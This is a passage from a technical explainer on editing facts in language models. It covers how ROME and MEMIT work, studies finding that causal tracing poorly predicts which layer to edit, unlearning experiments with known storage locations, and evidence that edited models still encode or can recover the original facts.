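s(k) = (k·C⁻¹k\*) / (k\*·C⁻¹k\*)

ROME contains a linear detector. Its score s(k) measures how much a key resembles the subject's key, using an inverse covariance much like the one in the Fisher discriminant. The edit moves the output along a fixed direction in proportion to that score.

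The formula doesn't guarantee the new answer for a paraphrase, because different wording can produce a different key. Suppose keys have two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.9, and k\* = (1, 0). A key at (1, 0.5) gets 55% of the intended change, and a key at (1, 1) gets only 10%. Averaging over random texts makes k\* more typical but doesn't remove the problem.

The edit doesn't cover related facts either. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit. Gradient descent also optimized v\* to produce the new answer in a particular set of prompts. Because the later layers are nonlinear, they may respond to v\* differently in other prompts.

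ROME often generalised well. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts for models to learn. After an edit to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the false answer was more likely than the true one for 99.9% of the edited prompts and 99.1% of the paraphrases. For similar subjects, which the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing.

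Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different tokens and layers of GPT-2 XL. On average, it worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also largest. This looked like good evidence that tracing finds the right place to edit.

### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, can store thousands at once. In a single layer, let the columns of K be the keys for the new facts, and let the columns of R be the changes that the layer should make to its outputs at those keys. The update to W is

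Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the matrix C from before multiplied by a large number, typically 15,000. This number sets how strongly the edit protects existing memories. MEMIT therefore gives up ROME's exact guarantee. For a single new fact with key k\*, the layer makes only a share q/(1 + q) of the requested change, where q = k\*·C₀⁻¹k\*.

MEMIT uses causal tracing to choose a range of layers to edit, which is layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the change needed in the residual stream at layer 8. The edit to layer 3 is meant to supply a sixth of that change. MEMIT then recomputes the activations and edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, then layer 5 to supply a quarter, and so on, until layer 8 has to supply all the rest. After 10,000 edits with real facts, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits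 one after another.

### Testing the link fact by fact

The agreement between ROME and causal tracing was between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, the best layers to edit should differ too.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the feed-forward outputs, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token. They also edited the fact with ROME at nine layers, ranging from the first to the last. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

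At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all facts and layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% may come from that layer, and tracing had little variance left to explain. But the result also held for paraphrases, where success varied more. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in paraphrase success, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

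Hase and colleagues then looked for an editing problem that tracing would predict better. They designed four variants and tested each with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. Both kinds of fine-tuning limited how far any weight could move. The ranges in the table cover these four editing methods. The table's example is a prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid, whose true completion is "Spain".

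| Editing problem | What the edit should do | Variance explained by layer alone | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make a false answer likely, such as "Sweden" | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run likely | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
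| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although noise corrupts the subject | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

The erasure row is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a fact is should help most with deleting it. Fact forcing has little practical use, but it closely resembles causal tracing because it uses the same noisy input and also tries to restore the true answer. It was the most favorable case for tracing, but the best policy was still to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

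The null result held in many checks, including a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, and a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it doesn't arise just because the effects for most facts are spread out. Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only short English prompts and two models, neither larger than 6 billion parameters.

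### Why tracing and editing come apart

Hase and colleagues think that tracing finds where activations carry a fact, whereas an editor needs to know where changing the weights would alter what the model expresses. Suppose layer 5 writes "Seattle" into the residual stream. Restoring the stream at layer 10 will bring the answer back, even if layer 10's weights have nothing to do with Seattle. This example doesn't quite match the experiment, which traced feed-forward outputs rather than the whole stream. But a restored feed-forward output might only help the model recognise the Space Needle, while weights elsewhere supply the city.

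An edit may also override a fact from a layer that doesn't store it. Hase and colleagues sum up this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". That is close to the original conjecture of Meng and colleagues, which would itself predict that the exact middle layer hardly matters. Hase and colleagues admit that it would be surprising if true, because swapping layers arbitrarily damages a transformer. (Both groups cite Zhao and colleagues, 2021, on swapping layers, but Meng and colleagues take from it that layers can change places with little effect.)

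The way ROME picks v\* helps explain overriding. It uses gradient descent through all the later layers, so it can find a value strong enough to outweigh whatever they add. The trained edits at random attention heads, described earlier, succeeded in a similar way.

Causal tracing may also be too unstable to predict anything about a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, traced the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 16 with one prompt, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. If rewording the prompt can move the result by eight layers, measurement error could explain some of the missing correlation between where tracing locates a fact and where edits succeed.

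Tracing can still help in choosing a layer that works on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success across the layers of two models that write by filling in hidden tokens. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers well beyond those that tracing identified. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) examines whether one fixed layer, found using gradients, works nearly as well for all facts as choosing a separate layer for each.

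### Does a better location make an edit last?

Rewrite scores only measure whether the answer changed. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that localization helps produce edits that persist when the question is asked differently or the model is retrained. They accept that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and attribute this to its focus on the output. It tends to select the parts of the model that extract a fact and format it as an answer. If an edit changes only those parts, the fact stays in the activations, and a question in another format may still retrieve it through other parts.

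Their alternative is to edit the feed-forward blocks that look the fact up. For a dataset of athletes in three sports, they trained linear probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. These aren't necessarily the layers with the highest accuracy, since a probe can stay accurate long after the lookup. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so the researchers first found the components that turn a fact into an answer, then the earlier feed-forward blocks that act through them.

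They fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a new answer, training only the components selected by lookup, by tracing or at random, with about the same number of trainable parameters in each case. When the edits assigned new sports to a set of 16 or 64 athletes, only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they scored more than 40 percentage points higher than the others. Edits placed by tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

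They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the information the edits were meant to remove when causal tracing had placed them, but only about 20% after lookup edits. The relearning test was informative only for this task, because in the others the old answers came back too easily or hardly at all, wherever the edit was. On the task of changing every athlete in a sport to golf, most selections also did about equally well on the other tests.

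*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) also reports that better localization, here of individual neurons, improved editing. Its edits disturbed similar facts less than those made by earlier methods based on causal tracing.

### When researchers know where the facts are

All these studies had to infer where the model stores a fact. Two other studies put facts into chosen weights, so they knew where the facts were stored, and then tested unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge instead of replacing it.

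In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used facts about invented authors from the TOFU dataset. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on the facts to keep. They then taught each model the facts to be forgotten, changing only a random 10% of its value vectors, which a feed-forward block adds up to form its output. Finally, they applied four unlearning methods to either those same vectors or a different random 10%.

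Knowing the right place to edit didn't help. No method was significantly better at removing the facts while keeping other knowledge when applied to the true region rather than the random one (every p-value was above 0.3). Output-based training might have failed to use any advantage the true region offered, so the researchers also trained the edited blocks to copy the outputs of a model that had never learned the facts. Blocks in the random region learned to do this about as well as those in the true region.

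Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *LACUNA*. They put the personal details of invented people into the weights of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept, and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

AUROC measures how well each unlearning method's changes picked out the weights holding the forgotten details. For email addresses in the smaller model, no existing method did much better than guessing. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.515, yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the true location. The oracle used a much simpler training objective, restricted to the right weights, and scored 0.915.

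The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and asked for the forgotten ones again. The models recovered far fewer email addresses after the oracle's edit than after the two methods that try to locate knowledge, and somewhat fewer than after SimNPO. For numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO and the oracle prevented recovery equally well.

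The two studies may not contradict each other. Lee and colleagues measured how well a model forgets and what else it loses, while the clearest benefit in *LACUNA* was resistance to relearning. *LACUNA* also used separate weights for the details to be kept, which probably makes a well-placed edit safer than in an ordinary model. Its oracle differs from SimNPO in its objective as well as in which weights it edits. The cleanest test would be to run the oracle's objective on a random set of weights of the same size, as Lee and colleagues did with their own objective, and then try to restore the facts.

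*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes a middle position and treats evidence about location as one input to the choice of weights to update.

### Is the old fact still readable after an edit?

Editing a layer's weights can't change activations in earlier layers, so a probe on those layers gives the same output as before the edit. What happens from the edited layer onwards is an open question.

Guo and colleagues trained probes on athletes whose sports they hadn't edited, then applied them to athletes whose sports they had edited. After edits placed by causal tracing, the probes still identified the original sport almost perfectly in some early layers, although the model now gave a different answer. After lookup edits, the probes detected the old sport less often and the new one in earlier layers. The choice of layers partly explains this advantage, because the researchers had placed the lookup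 edits according to where a probe starts to detect the sport. The multiple-choice and relearning results don't have this problem.

Hidden states can also reveal that someone has edited a fact. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) found that ROME made edited and unedited facts easier to separate along a single direction, and MEMIT did so to a lesser extent. Two editors that use a trained network to compute the weight change left the two kinds of fact linearly inseparable.

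The old answer can return in the model's behaviour too. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes edited models that give the new answer to a plain question but return to the old answer when the context mentions it. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered about 80% of edited facts by changing only the model's input. They tested three models and five editors on facts they hadn't used to develop the method, so the input can't simply have contained the answers.

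*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for ROME and MEMIT. Switching off a small set of weights in an edited layer, shared across edits, made the original answer more likely than the new one again for 68–82% of edits that hadn't been used to find the set. Before those weights were switched off, the edited models almost never preferred the original answer. In GPT-2 XL and a Llama model, the edit seemed to write an unusually strong signal that attention in later layers picked up, while the later feed-forward blocks behaved much as before. Blocking the shared weights while ROME was making new edits cut its success rate from 98% to 38%.

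On this account, the edits suppress the old fact without overwriting it. That would help explain why facts that depend on the edited one often don't change with it. It also fits the override hypothesis, since a strong enough signal could override a fact stored in other layers. But recovering the old answer doesn't show whether the edited layer kept part of it or other layers stored it all along.
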